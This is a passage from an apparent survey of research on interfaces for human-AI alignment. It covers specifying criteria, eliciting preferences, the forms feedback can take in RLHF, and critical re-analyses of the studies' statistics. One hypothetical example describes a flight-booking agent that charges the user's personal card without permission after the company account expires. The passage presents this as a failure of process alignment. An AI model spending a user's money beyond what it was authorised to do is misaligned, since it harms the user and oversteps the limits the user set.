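Agreement on each of the three objectives can come before, during or after the work, which gives nine combinations. Some of the less obvious ones are useful. For example, a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues writes code first and then translates it into plain-language steps, which the user can edit to generate new code. Terry and colleagues call a stand-in like these steps a surrogate process. Participants in a user study found that the steps helped them understand and debug the code. Agreeing afterwards would be a poor choice for an action that is hard or impossible to undo.

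The objectives also help to spot missing features. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, has a "chaos" setting that makes its images more varied, but it doesn't show what a given value will do. PromptPaint, a research tool, lets users blend two prompts. Terry and colleagues suggest that it could also show what each prompt produces alone, so that a user mixing two painting styles could see whether the system can paint in either one. They test none of these suggestions, and they leave deceptive AI largely outside their scope.

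### Repeated use

Long and Chilton keep these three objectives, add two that concern repeated use, and illustrate all five with their flight-booking agent. The exchange about LaGuardia and JFK is their example of specification. Process alignment fails when the company's payment account has expired and the agent charges the user's own card without asking. The user authorised a booking but did not agree to pay for it personally. For evaluation, "Your flight is confirmed" is too little information. A better report includes the $350 price, a warning that the flight lands 30 minutes after the user's deadline, and a button for finding an earlier one.

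Adaptation alignment is about what the agent should carry over to later tasks. A one-off permission to charge the user's personal card can become routine, as the saved $100 trade-off can, and the user then keeps advancing money to their employer. Long and Chilton would have the agent offer to switch back to the company account when it works again.

Recalibration alignment concerns changes in the user. After several good bookings, someone may stop reading the full itinerary, or assume the agent remembers that they will use JFK to save $100 when it has stored no such preference. The agent could say that the preference applies only to this booking. Long and Chilton don't count every change in the user as progress, because the goal is for the user's trust to match what the agent can do.

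No one yet knows whether designers who use *SPEAR*'s five headings build better agents. The two additions affect which kind of study is suitable, because a one-hour laboratory session is too short to show a workaround turning into a habit. Researchers would need to observe the same people over weeks or months.

### A review of 411 papers

Six interfaces are too few to show where a field has concentrated its efforts. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) attempted a systematic count, starting with 34,213 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024, mostly from leading conferences in HCI, language processing and machine learning. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,136. The team kept papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers can integrate human values into AI systems, or how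 to design interfaces for people and AI systems to work together. After they also excluded research on speech, games, mobile devices and accessibility, among other topics, 411 papers remained.

Another team would struggle to repeat the paper selection exactly. Shen and colleagues say a paper needed at least one keyword from a list including "human", "model" and "algorithm". Nearly every machine-learning abstract contains one of these, yet only 6% of the papers passed, so the actual rule was probably stricter.

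The project leader annotated all the papers, and twelve colleagues each annotated a share. They developed categories from these notes, and then two people independently recorded which categories each paper addressed. The two agreed 78% of the time, but this figure is not corrected for chance. If a category applies to a fifth of papers, two people who assign it at random at that rate will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If it applies to half of them, chance agreement is only 50%, so 78% would be much more impressive.

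The resulting framework has two directions. Research on aligning AI to humans covers what people value, how they express it and how developers can build it into a system. Research on aligning humans to AI covers how people learn to understand and criticise AI systems, and how people and society change as they use them. The second label is slightly misleading, since it sounds as if people should adopt the machine's goals, which Shen and colleagues do not mean.

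They find that research in both directions neglects long-term interaction. Most alignment research treats human goals as fixed, although using AI changes how people work and what they want from it. One study they cite found that AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they perceived writing. Relatively few papers studied systems that people could adjust while using them, and most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was the less capable partner.

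Shen and colleagues examined the modelling of human values by matching the papers to a list of 69 values, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and extended with values that people want from AI tools. No paper in the sample examined loyalty or protecting the environment. They consider such values important and overlooked, although some may matter less to the systems that researchers were building. They also point out that people rank their values, and that algorithms trained on preference datasets may favour the majority's priorities. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, also identifies value modelling as a problem that needs attention and describes alignment as iterative and two-way.

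Mutual understanding is the other large gap. Many researchers have tried to explain particular AI decisions to users, but few have taught people the general skills they need to judge AI systems. To learn about people, developers rely mostly on ratings and rankings, and make little use of the sketches, gestures and other signals that HCI researchers study.

These counts stop in January 2024, and some gaps have since closed. For example, Shen and colleagues list simulated human feedback as underexplored, but AI models now supply many of the comparisons that developers use for training. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025), a workshop proposal, still lists long-term use as an open question, but it promotes the same bidirectional view of alignment, so it is hardly an independent check.

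### From a table to an experiment

HH-RLHF has the plainest interface in Shi's table, similar to the comparison screen that ChatGPT shows to casual users. DxHF differs from it in three ways. It replaces the text with claims, adds a way to switch views, and highlights matches. If annotators judge more accurately with DxHF than with plain text, any of these changes could be responsible.

None of the six rows combines full text with highlighting. In such a design, the answers would stay as written, but when the annotator points at a sentence, the screen would highlight the sentence in the other answer on the same subject. This would fill the empty display cell and leave sampling, transformation and feedback unchanged. It would also avoid a risk in DxHF, where the model that extracts the claims could omit or distort one.

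The researcher should then find out whether anyone has tried it, beginning with the experiments in the DxHF paper, and consider why it might fail. Highlighting draws attention to sentences that have a counterpart in the other answer. If two answers about a medicine give different maximum doses, highlighting both numbers exposes the conflict. But if one answer adds an invented side effect, the other has no matching sentence, and the annotator may pass over the false claim. So a reasonable hypothesis is that highlighting raises accuracy when the answers contradict each other and lowers it when a false claim appears in only one.

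To test this, the researcher could build four versions of the screen, showing either full text or claims, each with and without highlighting. Each participant would use one version, on pairs for which the better answer is known. Comparing the two versions with highlighting to the two without uses everyone's judgments. The researcher needs about 2,200 judgments on each side of this comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 64% to 68% at the 5% significance level. In total, that takes 220 people judging 20 pairs each, or about 430 if one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.05 with each other. The study needs this many judgments for each of the two kinds of pair. Testing whether highlighting helps more with claims than with full text would take four times as many judgments to detect a difference of the same size.

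If highlighting raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on contradictions and lowered it by 6 on one-sided falsehoods, it would improve overall accuracy only when contradictions made up more than 60% of the pairs. The researcher would therefore also have to find out how common each kind is in real preference data.

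## Helping people say what they want from a system

Before people can judge a system's answers, someone has to decide what a good answer is and write it down. They can write it as an instruction for what a model should do in one task, a criterion that an output passes or fails, or a principle, which is a broader rule. Developers can add principles to a model's instructions or use them in training, and an agent's principles may cover which actions need permission. Writing any of these is part of what Terry and colleagues call specification alignment.

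### Why intentions are hard to write down

People leave things out partly because a full description takes effort. Someone who asks for a TODO app could list every feature they want, but choosing an existing app might be quicker.

They also may not know what they can ask for. Designers use the word "affordance" for an element of an interface that communicates what a system can do, such as the handle on Norman's filing cabinet. A chat box has few affordances. It accepts a request for a limerick or a tax return, but doesn't show which the model does well. Developers often show a few example requests, but these cannot show the limits of such a general system.

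In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) had eight technology professionals write rules for chatbots. The participants struggled to imagine how an answer with no glaring errors could be better, and they found it hard to turn a reaction into a rule. Someone might dislike that a chatbot didn't introduce itself, but the rules that worked best stated what should happen and when, such as "Introduce yourself at the start of the conversation".

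### Criteria drift

Even people who write clear criteria may change them once they start applying them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a study of nine developers who had all built software on language models for a company or product. Each spent up to 40 minutes on a video call, thinking aloud while writing tests for a model that extracted well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

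Nine developers used a tool called EvalGen. GPT-4 first reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. The developer then chooses whether a short program or another language model should check each criterion. While GPT-4 writes several candidate checks, the developer grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those grades. Developers can also grade some outputs before seeing any criteria, as two of the nine did.

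Grading changed the participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

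Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working on one task can't establish that, and some criteria, such as a legal limit on length, don't depend on what the model writes. The researchers also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. This makes drift harder to interpret, since the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered what they really wanted, or may have lowered their standards to suit a model that kept breaking it. A developer could tell these apart by keeping the old criterion, scoring outputs on both versions and asking whether users would return to the stricter one if they saw a better model's output.

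Later work describes similar changes outside software teams. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a team building an educational chatbot, found that experts made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them. The experts also saw the chatbot's outputs beside an AI judge's ratings and considered whether the criteria captured anything meaningful. Yet *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a text-scoring tool, reports that several evaluation tools still require users to state their criteria at the start.

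### From a vague instruction to a test

The prompt in the EvalGen study included the instruction "Do not extract hashtags as entities." Two participants understood this differently. If an output drew on the hashtag #Nike, one did not want Nike extracted at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the # character, which suited only the second participant.

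Suppose a developer shares the first participant's view but has not yet noticed the ambiguity. The table follows the criterion through three invented outputs.

| Tweet | Entities extracted | Developer's verdict | Version 1: no # in the output | Version 2: no entity matches a hashtag | Version 3: every entity appears outside a hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First marathon done! #justdoit | #justdoit | Bad | Fail | Fail | Fail |
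| New shoes day #Nike | Nike | Bad | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Nike is opening a shop in Leeds #Nike | Nike, Leeds | Good | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The developer writes version 1 after seeing the first output. The second output passes version 1, but the developer dislikes it and writes version 2. The third output fails version 2 even though the tweet plainly discusses Nike, and the developer realizes that they were objecting to names found only in hashtags. The developer states that objection in version 3, and a program can check whether an output meets version 3 by deleting the hashtags from the tweet and searching the remaining text for each extracted name.

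Version 3 still isn't final, because the program will reject a good output if a tweet mentions NYC and the model extracts "New York City". A language model could recognise the abbreviation, but participants in the EvalGen study found checks by language models harder to trust, partly because they were harder to edit than code.

### Letting the model ask

A developer can discover these distinctions by reading outputs, but a model could also bring them up by asking questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) classified methods by whether people label examples or write freely, and by whether the system can adapt its next question to the last answer. Existing methods covered three of the four combinations: labelling a fixed set of examples, labelling examples that the system selects as it learns, and writing a prompt. They found no method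 that combined free writing with adaptive questions, so they had GPT-4 interview people.

They also wrote down what a method should minimise, averaged over users:

α × (cost to the user) + β × (disagreement between the user and the model)

The weights α and β express how much the designer cares about each. A long interview can therefore be worse than a short prompt, even if the model learns more from the interview. The experiments gave every method five minutes and compared what the model had learned, so there was no need to set the weights.

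Each of the 388 participants specified which articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph. Others answered open or yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, or judged examples that GPT-4 invented. For articles, two more groups labelled existing news stories. Each combination of topic and method had 20 to 30 people. Everyone then answered test questions, and GPT-4 used each person's paragraph, labels or transcript to estimate the probability that they would say yes to each question. An estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

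The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score, and in 7 of 10 on a score that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, although the groups on the bread topic were too small to establish a difference. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

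GPT-4 did slightly worse with the email paragraphs than with no information about the user. This could be noise, but some people had written rules that they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. An interviewer that asked about a university address would have found this exception.

Being interviewed might also have changed what people wanted. Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test question after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and saw no effect. But if an interview moves some people towards yes and as many others towards no, the shares stay the same. To detect such changes, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after the interview.

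### Turning reactions into principles

An interview still requires people to put their preferences into words. Petridis and colleagues built ConstitutionMaker for people who know that they like or dislike an answer but can't say why. It shows three possible answers at each turn of a conversation with a chatbot. The user can praise an answer, criticise it or rewrite it. If the user praises or criticises an answer, a language model suggests three reasons, and the user picks one or writes another. The model turns the reason, or the difference between the original and the rewrite, into a principle and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. The user can then rewind the conversation to see whether the chatbot follows the principle.

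Fourteen professionals at a large technology company spent 20 minutes with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a reduced version, writing principles for two chatbots, a holiday planner and a meal planner. The reduced version showed one answer at a time and left participants to write their own principles. Petridis and colleagues balanced the order of the tools and which chatbot went with which tool.

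| Measure (averages) | ConstitutionMaker | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Principles guide the chatbot effectively (1–7) | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| Easy to convert feedback into principles (1–7) | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| Quick and efficient to write principles (1–7) | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Mentally hard work (1–7) | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |

All five differences were statistically significant. However, the tools differed in both the number of answers shown and the help with writing, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The first four measures are opinions, and the fifth is a count that the researchers had encouraged participants to raise by suggesting at least ten principles. Nobody tested the finished chatbots on new conversations.

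The tools also led to different mistakes. With the reduced version, people often wrote principles that were too vague to change anything, such as "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences." That participant had wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning meals. ConstitutionMaker sometimes made principles too narrow. When one participant praised the holiday planner for asking questions and chose a reason that mentioned the budget, the resulting principle made it ask only about the budget. With either tool, principles could also conflict with each other. One person using the reduced version asked for at least ten recommendations, then later for exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between the two.

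Another concern is whether the principles express the participants' own preferences. Participants produced 95 principles with ConstitutionMaker, and 45 of these came from a reason that the model wrote and the participant selected. Some participants said that the suggestions put their own half-formed objections into words. But the budget principle began with a suggested reason that captured only part of what the participant liked. Choosing from three plausible reasons is easier than finding the right one, so participants would rate the tool highly for ease and efficiency whether or not they had chosen the right reason.

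### Questions make people less careful

Since 2023, researchers have begun training models to ask better questions instead of only prompting them to. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues start with a full profile of a user, generate questions that the profile answers, and remove the answers one at a time. They then train a model to recover the missing information by asking. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) uses questions to find out what a person means by a subjective attribute, and notes that models still rarely ask for clarification in practice.

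People's judgments of clarifying questions are weak evidence of whether the questions help. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students compared questions that two systems had generated for vague, machine-written coding requests. The students could judge whether a question was clear, but they couldn't test whether it helped them say what they wanted, because the requests weren't their own.

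In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead studied what people do after answering an assistant's questions. They recruited 180 people online to make three everyday decisions each with a simulated assistant. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the others received a recommendation immediately. Each decision had three fixed requirements, and two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of them. In one task, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation respected that choice, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive.

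As Li and colleagues would have hoped, participants who answered the questions felt better understood (an average rating of 5.4 out of 7, against 4.9), were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9), and asked for fewer changes because of taste (in 11% of cases, against 19%). But they also spent less time reviewing each recommendation (an average of 55 seconds, against 81) and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged (52%, against 39%).

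People who were asked questions first also accepted more of the correct recommendations, 76% against 61% without questions. The gap in acceptance between correct and faulty recommendations was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without, so the questions made people more willing to accept a recommendation but hardly any better at telling which ones to accept. Some of that willingness was justified, because the recommendations made after questions matched people's stated preferences, while the others matched preferences picked at random.

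If people accept 39% of faulty recommendations without questions and 52% with them, the questions must reduce the share of faulty recommendations by at least a quarter to avoid increasing the number people accept (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). This estimate is rough because it assumes that people would accept the same proportions if faults were rarer than in the experiment. Questions about taste may not make recommendations any less likely to break a user's requirements.

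People accepted faulty recommendations more often when the fault lay in a part the assistant had asked them about (60%) than when it lay elsewhere (43%). Answering a question may make people feel that the subject is settled, or a paragraph that matches their choice may simply look right. Zheng and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received. They suggest that the assistant run extra checks on the parts it asked about, or ask users afterwards to compare the recommendation with their requirements, but they have not tested either remedy.

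### Writing policies for a model

A policy for a public chatbot has to cover situations that the people writing it will never encounter as users. *Policy Maps* (2024) presents a tool that maps a model's real behaviour, so that experts can find a troublesome region and write a rule for it. In a short session, experts identified problems such as summaries that assumed people's gender or repeated hurtful names.

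*PolicyPad* (2025) lets a small group draft a policy together and try it on a model as they write. Its designers first observed nine mental health experts for 15 weeks, then ran eight sessions with 22 experts in mental health and law. The groups produced more novel policies with PolicyPad than with a baseline tool, including procedures for emergencies and rules on when the model should defer to a human expert or ask for missing information. Engineers writing a policy might leave these out. But novelty doesn't show that a policy is right or that a model can follow it.

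Other researchers test the wording by looking for disagreement between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses requests that force a trade-off between values, and links differences in the models' behaviour to problems in the written specification. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) has models from several companies apply the same written rules to real conversations, then examines the rules on which they disagree. The models must come from different companies because related models share biases and may agree even when a rule is ambiguous.

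Such judges might well disagree about Nike when given the hashtag instruction, which would reveal the ambiguity before the developer had graded anything. But disagreement can only expose problems with what someone has written. If the developer also dislikes descriptions that repeat gossip but has never said so, every judge could pass them.

### Finding the cases that the criteria miss

People can be satisfied with a bad specification. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people made 120 assessments of software requirements that Claude and Llama wrote from food-safety regulations. They rated the requirements highly overall, including for completeness, but their comments also pointed out omitted clauses and invented details.

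A more direct test is to have people grade outputs and count how many of the rejected ones pass the written criteria. Shankar and colleagues ran this test with EvalGen on two further tasks, grading every output themselves. On summaries of medical calls, three checks caught a third of the 27 bad outputs. On product descriptions, four checks caught 73% of the 49 bad outputs but also rejected 39% of the good ones. An automatic system that chose its own criteria used nine checks on the product descriptions, caught 49% of the bad ones and rejected the same share of good ones as EvalGen. Having people choose the criteria helped on this task, although those people had designed the tool.

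The outputs used for this test need to be new, because people have already adjusted the criteria to fit the ones they have seen. There also need to be many of them. If 5% of outputs have a fault that nobody has thought of, someone who reads n outputs at random has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of seeing at least one example. That chance is 40% for ten outputs, about as many as most people would grade before losing patience, and 64% for the 20 that one EvalGen participant wanted to make compulsory. Reaching 95% takes 59 outputs. The inputs also have to resemble what users will send. People testing chatbots with ConstitutionMaker tended to try the most common requests or the ones that interested them, and a parent with a severely allergic child might send a request of neither kind.

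## Choosing the form in which people give feedback

Once there are outputs to judge, a designer has to decide what kinds of answer people can give. Someone who reads two summaries of a news article could score each one, pick the better one, or say they can't tell. The table compares these and other forms.

| Form of feedback | What the developer gets | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
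| Rating | A number for each output, comparable across sessions | A judgment of each output, often with nothing beside it | People use the scale the same way each time |
| Pairwise choice | The better of two outputs | Many comparisons, since each gives at most one bit | People's order of preference stays the same from pair to pair |
| Ranking | An order of several outputs, convertible to pairs | Reading all of them and keeping them in mind | A single consistent order exists |
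| Ranking with distances | An order and the rough size of the gaps | An extra decision about each output | Both of the above: one order, and a steady scale |
| Group comparison | Many pairs from one judgment | Finding two groups that are each fairly uniform | Nearly everything in one group is better than nearly everything in the other |
| "I don't know" | A warning that a label would be unreliable | A judgment that yields no label | People can tell when they can't judge |

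Ratings seem to offer the most information, but an annotator's scale can drift. Suppose an annotator gives one answer 60 in the morning, becomes ten points stricter after lunch, and gives a better answer 58 instead of 68. A developer comparing the two scores will get the order wrong. If the annotator had seen the answers side by side, the change in strictness wouldn't have mattered. One annotator in PRISM scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, which suggests that drift can be much larger than in this example.

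Pairwise choices don't require a rating scale, but they can contradict each other. Someone comparing three holidays might choose A over B for the price, B over C for the weather and C over A for the food. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those three choices would give all three holidays the same reward, as if the person had no preference among them.

### Rankings and correlated pairs

Ranking is appealing because annotators read fewer answers for each comparison they produce. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so InstructGPT's annotators produced 6 when they ranked 4 answers and 36 when they ranked 9. Judging the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers instead of 9.

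But some of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers are redundant, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so ranking them gives at most log₂(362,880) = 18.5 bits of information, whereas 36 independent choices could give 36 bits. For four answers, the maximums are 4.6 and 6 bits, so longer rankings contain a larger share of redundant pairs. They still give more information for the same amount of reading, because someone who read nine answers in separate pairs would compare only four or five pairs.

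Mistakes are correlated too. If an annotator misses an invented fact and ranks the worst of nine answers first, that one slip reverses eight pairs, and training a reward model as if the pairs were independent counts it as eight separate votes for the false answer. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together, as OpenAI did, doesn't reveal the mistake. If different people judged separate pairs, someone else might notice it.

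A ranking also can't record the holiday-maker's contradiction. The person has to put one holiday first, so the data look consistent. A developer who wants to know whether annotators have a stable order of preference should therefore collect at least some comparisons of separate pairs.

### An experiment with six interfaces

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared several of these forms in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which they wrote in 2022 but posted only in October 2026. The paper concerns software that adjusts a few settings to suit one person. Such software is related to RLHF but has no reward model shared across many annotators.

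One design taxonomy classifies feedback interfaces by how many options they show at once (one, two or more) and by whether people rate the options, order them or do both. Orderings can allow ties or forbid them. The classification depends more on the wording of the question than on the layout. For example, an interface that shows four animations together and asks how close each is to what the user has in mind counts as a rating interface, because the user compares each animation with an idea rather than with the other three.

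From this taxonomy they built six interfaces:

- one slider for one option
- a choice between two options, with ties allowed
- several sliders, one for each option
- a ranking without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking with ties and distances, in which people drag options into boxes on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent"

All six also had an "I don't know" option. Each participant used one interface to tune either a program that summarised news articles, with four settings, or one that adjusted the colours of photographs, with five. The first four rounds showed varied results chosen in advance. After that, an optimiser used the person's answers to choose what to show next, and the person could stop once satisfied. The task ended after at most 20 rounds. Each person did this for three articles or three photographs.

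Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360, or 30 for each combination of interface and task. Among other checks, they removed people who spent less than three seconds on a round of summaries. If some interfaces encourage quicker clicking, this check would remove more of their users and make the remaining groups less comparable.

The interfaces also needed different optimisers. Both slider interfaces used standard Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the ratings and looks for settings likely to score higher. The interface for choosing between two options used EUBO, which infers from people's choices how much they like each result. The three ranking interfaces used an extended version of EUBO. A difference in results between sliders and rankings could therefore come from the optimiser rather than the interface. Ou and colleagues found that every optimiser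 beat random search on four artificial test problems, but that doesn't show that they work equally well with people.

The single slider was slow. People using it spent longer on each option than people who chose between two options or used several sliders, and they went through more rounds before stopping. Ranking with ties took longer per round than choosing between two options because there was more to look at. When people judged summaries, both methods took about the same time per option. Ou and colleagues say the same of photographs, but their results table lists a significant difference.

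### Ties and "I don't know"

When someone calls a comparison a tie, the developer learns that the two outputs have similar rewards. An "I don't know" gives the developer no information about the outputs, although it may show that the question was too hard.

Ou and colleagues found that people need both a way to mark a tie and a way to say "I don't know". For summaries, participants whose ranking interface did not allow ties used "I don't know" roughly six times as often as those who could mark a tie. Some of them had presumably decided that two summaries were equally good and had no other way to say so. A single slider has a similar problem, because leaving it in the middle could mean "average" or "no idea".

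People marked ties most often when ranking with distances, partly because of how the interfaces work. A screen with four options has six pairs that could tie, while a screen with two has only one, and people using several sliders rarely leave two at exactly the same value. A fairer comparison is with the other ranking interface that allowed ties, and there too people marked more ties when they had labelled boxes.

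How developers handle ties matters as much as whether they offer a button for them. Ou and colleagues discarded both kinds of answer before running the optimiser, because EUBO can't represent them. Discarding ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 60 call it a tie, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model would give a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, A's share falls to 60% and the difference to about 0.4.

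### Whether distances help

Ou and colleagues recommend ranking with distances, and they report that it achieved higher utility than every other interface on both tasks. Utility here is a number for how much the person likes a result. For the sliders they took it from people's own ratings, and for the other interfaces from the optimiser's estimates. Their table of results contains these differences from ranking with distances, where a negative number means that the interface did worse:

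| Interface | Summaries | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | −0.078 (p = 0.012) | −0.123 (p < 0.001) |
| Several sliders | −0.042 (p = 0.169) | −0.183 (p < 0.001) |
| Choice between two | +0.229 (p < 0.001) | −0.170 (p < 0.001) |
| Ranking without ties | −0.007 (p = 0.780) | −0.061 (p = 0.032) |
| Ranking with ties | −0.024 (p = 0.390) | −0.062 (p = 0.028) |

The results for photographs support the claim. For summaries, the table shows that ranking with distances beat only the single slider and did significantly worse than pairwise choices. The accompanying text reports the opposite for pairwise choices, so either the text or a sign in the table is wrong. If the sign is wrong, the claim holds for pairwise choices, but the differences between ranking with distances and the other two ranking interfaces are still far too small to distinguish from chance. The table also shows that pairwise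 choices led to significantly shorter summaries than ranking with distances, and brevity was part of the task. The text reports the reverse of this result too.

Even the result for photographs is hard to interpret. A person who drops a photograph into the "Excellent" box gives it 100, while someone equally pleased might push a slider only to 85. The optimiser's estimates also depend on how much data it receives, and it received less when people marked more ties. Ou and colleagues describe fitting the optimiser to the order of the options, so the distances apparently didn't affect what it proposed next.

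Independent measures of quality are inconclusive. The summaries became shorter over the rounds, but none of four measures of their overlap with a human-written summary changed significantly.

No form of feedback consistently had the highest satisfaction ratings either. For summaries, the fitted averages are 69 out of 100 for choosing between two, 65 for ranking with distances and 59 for ranking with ties. For photographs, they are 64 for ranking with ties, 60 for ranking with distances and 58 for choosing between two. People judging photographs rated their feedback as 14 points clearer when they ranked with distances than when they chose between two, but people judging summaries did not rate it as clearer.

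A designer could reasonably conclude from this study that a slider alone is a poor way to collect one person's repeated judgments, and that ties need their own button. For text, choosing between two options is at least as well supported as ranking, which Ou and colleagues recommend.

### Comparing groups

When a person ranks several outputs, the ranking can be split into multiple pairwise comparisons. Interactive groupwise comparison, the system with the circular chart in Shi's table, also gets multiple pairs from one judgment, by having the person compare two whole groups of outputs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the system and test it on simulated robots.

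The groups range from single videos of the robot's movements to large sets of similar ones, and the person can remove any video that doesn't belong before saying which group is better. Suppose one group has eight videos and the other five. That allows 8 × 5 = 40 pairs, but the system samples only eight, the size of the larger group, and includes every video at least once. When Kompatscher and colleagues used all the possible pairs, the robot often settled into mediocre behaviour.

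The system also suggests groups to compare. It trains three reward models from different starting points and measures how much they disagree. The score for a pair of groups is

disagreement between the groups / (size ratio × disagreement within the groups)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The suggestions therefore favour groups that are similar in size, uniform inside and hard for the reward models to order. The chart doesn't display the rewards the models predict, because the designers didn't want them to influence the person's choice.

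In a first test, three simulated users gave feedback on six tasks, with five runs of each. One judged pairs, one judged the suggested groups, and one chose its own groups. Robots trained with the user that chose its own groups scored higher than those trained on pairwise feedback, by 69.34% according to Kompatscher and colleagues. They had rescaled the rewards so that the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 1, and the percentage seems to be a difference on that scale, because their other reported gains, 41.3% for suggested groups over pairs and 28.04% for chosen groups over suggested ones, add up to exactly 69.34%, which ratios would not do. So the gain is about 0.69 of the spread of the middle half of results, which is sizeable, but it doesn't mean that the robots earned 69% more reward.

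Much of the gain came from collecting more preferences. On average, the simulated users supplied 400 preferences from pairs, 690 from chosen groups and 1,209 from suggested groups. When Kompatscher and colleagues held the number of preferences equal, suggested groups did significantly worse than pairs. Chosen groups averaged 0.92 against 0.58 for pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The simulated users also had an advantage over real people, because they chose their groups by looking up the true rewards, so their comparisons covered the whole range from bad to good. A real person would have to find such groups by watching videos.

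The second test used human participants, ten researchers and practitioners with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. Each used both interfaces, in a balanced order, to teach a simulated robot to hop to the right. They gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds per interface, and the system retrained the robot after each round. Kompatscher and colleagues told them to prefer movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker, so there was a ground truth.

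The measured outcomes mostly favoured groups. Nine of the ten participants gave more preferences with groups than with pairs, and the average increase was 86.7%. The share of preferences that contradicted the ground truth was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. If these errors were random, the improvement in accuracy would be worth about 11% more labels by the earlier formula for wasted labels, so nearly all the benefit would come from the number of preferences. But the extra preferences are correlated, like those from a ranking, because one judgement about two groups produces several preferences. The robot that learned from groups was better for seven of the ten participants, which would happen at least 17% of the time if neither interface had an advantage.

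Participants rated groupwise comparison as more efficient and useful than pairwise comparison, but harder to use. Nine felt that it gave them more control. The participant whose groupwise session produced the best robot overall still found pairs quicker to judge and less mentally demanding. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend keeping each round below 200 behaviours and training people well. The method also requires people to look over several outputs at a glance, which they can't do with eight long chat answers.

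### Two meanings of "better"

All these forms leave open what people mean when they mark one output as better. The delivery game used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues makes the ambiguity precise. With −1 for a move, +1 for a coin and +50 for arriving, as before, suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination, coins disappear once collected, and an annotator compares two routes of three moves each:

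- Route A heads straight for the destination. It scores −3 and ends three moves away.
- Route B collects two coins while heading in the opposite direction. It scores −3 + 2 = −1 and ends nine moves away.

The partial-return model assumes that people prefer the route with the higher score so far. B leads by 2 points, so the logistic formula gives an 88% chance that the annotator picks B.

The regret model assumes that people prefer the route that gives up less of the best possible total. From the start, that total is 50 − 6 = 44. After route A, the vehicle can still finish with −3 + 50 − 3 = 44, so A's regret is 0. After route B, it can finish with only −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, so B's regret is 4. The formula now gives a 98% chance that the annotator picks A.

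Most RLHF algorithms assume that annotators judge by partial return. If the annotator judges by regret and picks route A, which scored less, such an algorithm could fit that choice by wrongly assigning a higher reward to the squares themselves than to coins.

### Getting people to use one meaning

Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by looking for a model that fits people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose as the model assumes. Besides displaying the numbers, they taught people a rule or reworded the question. The table shows the percentage of choices that agreed with each standard, in the control group and then in the group steered towards that standard.

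| What the researchers changed | People per group | Agreement with score so far | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
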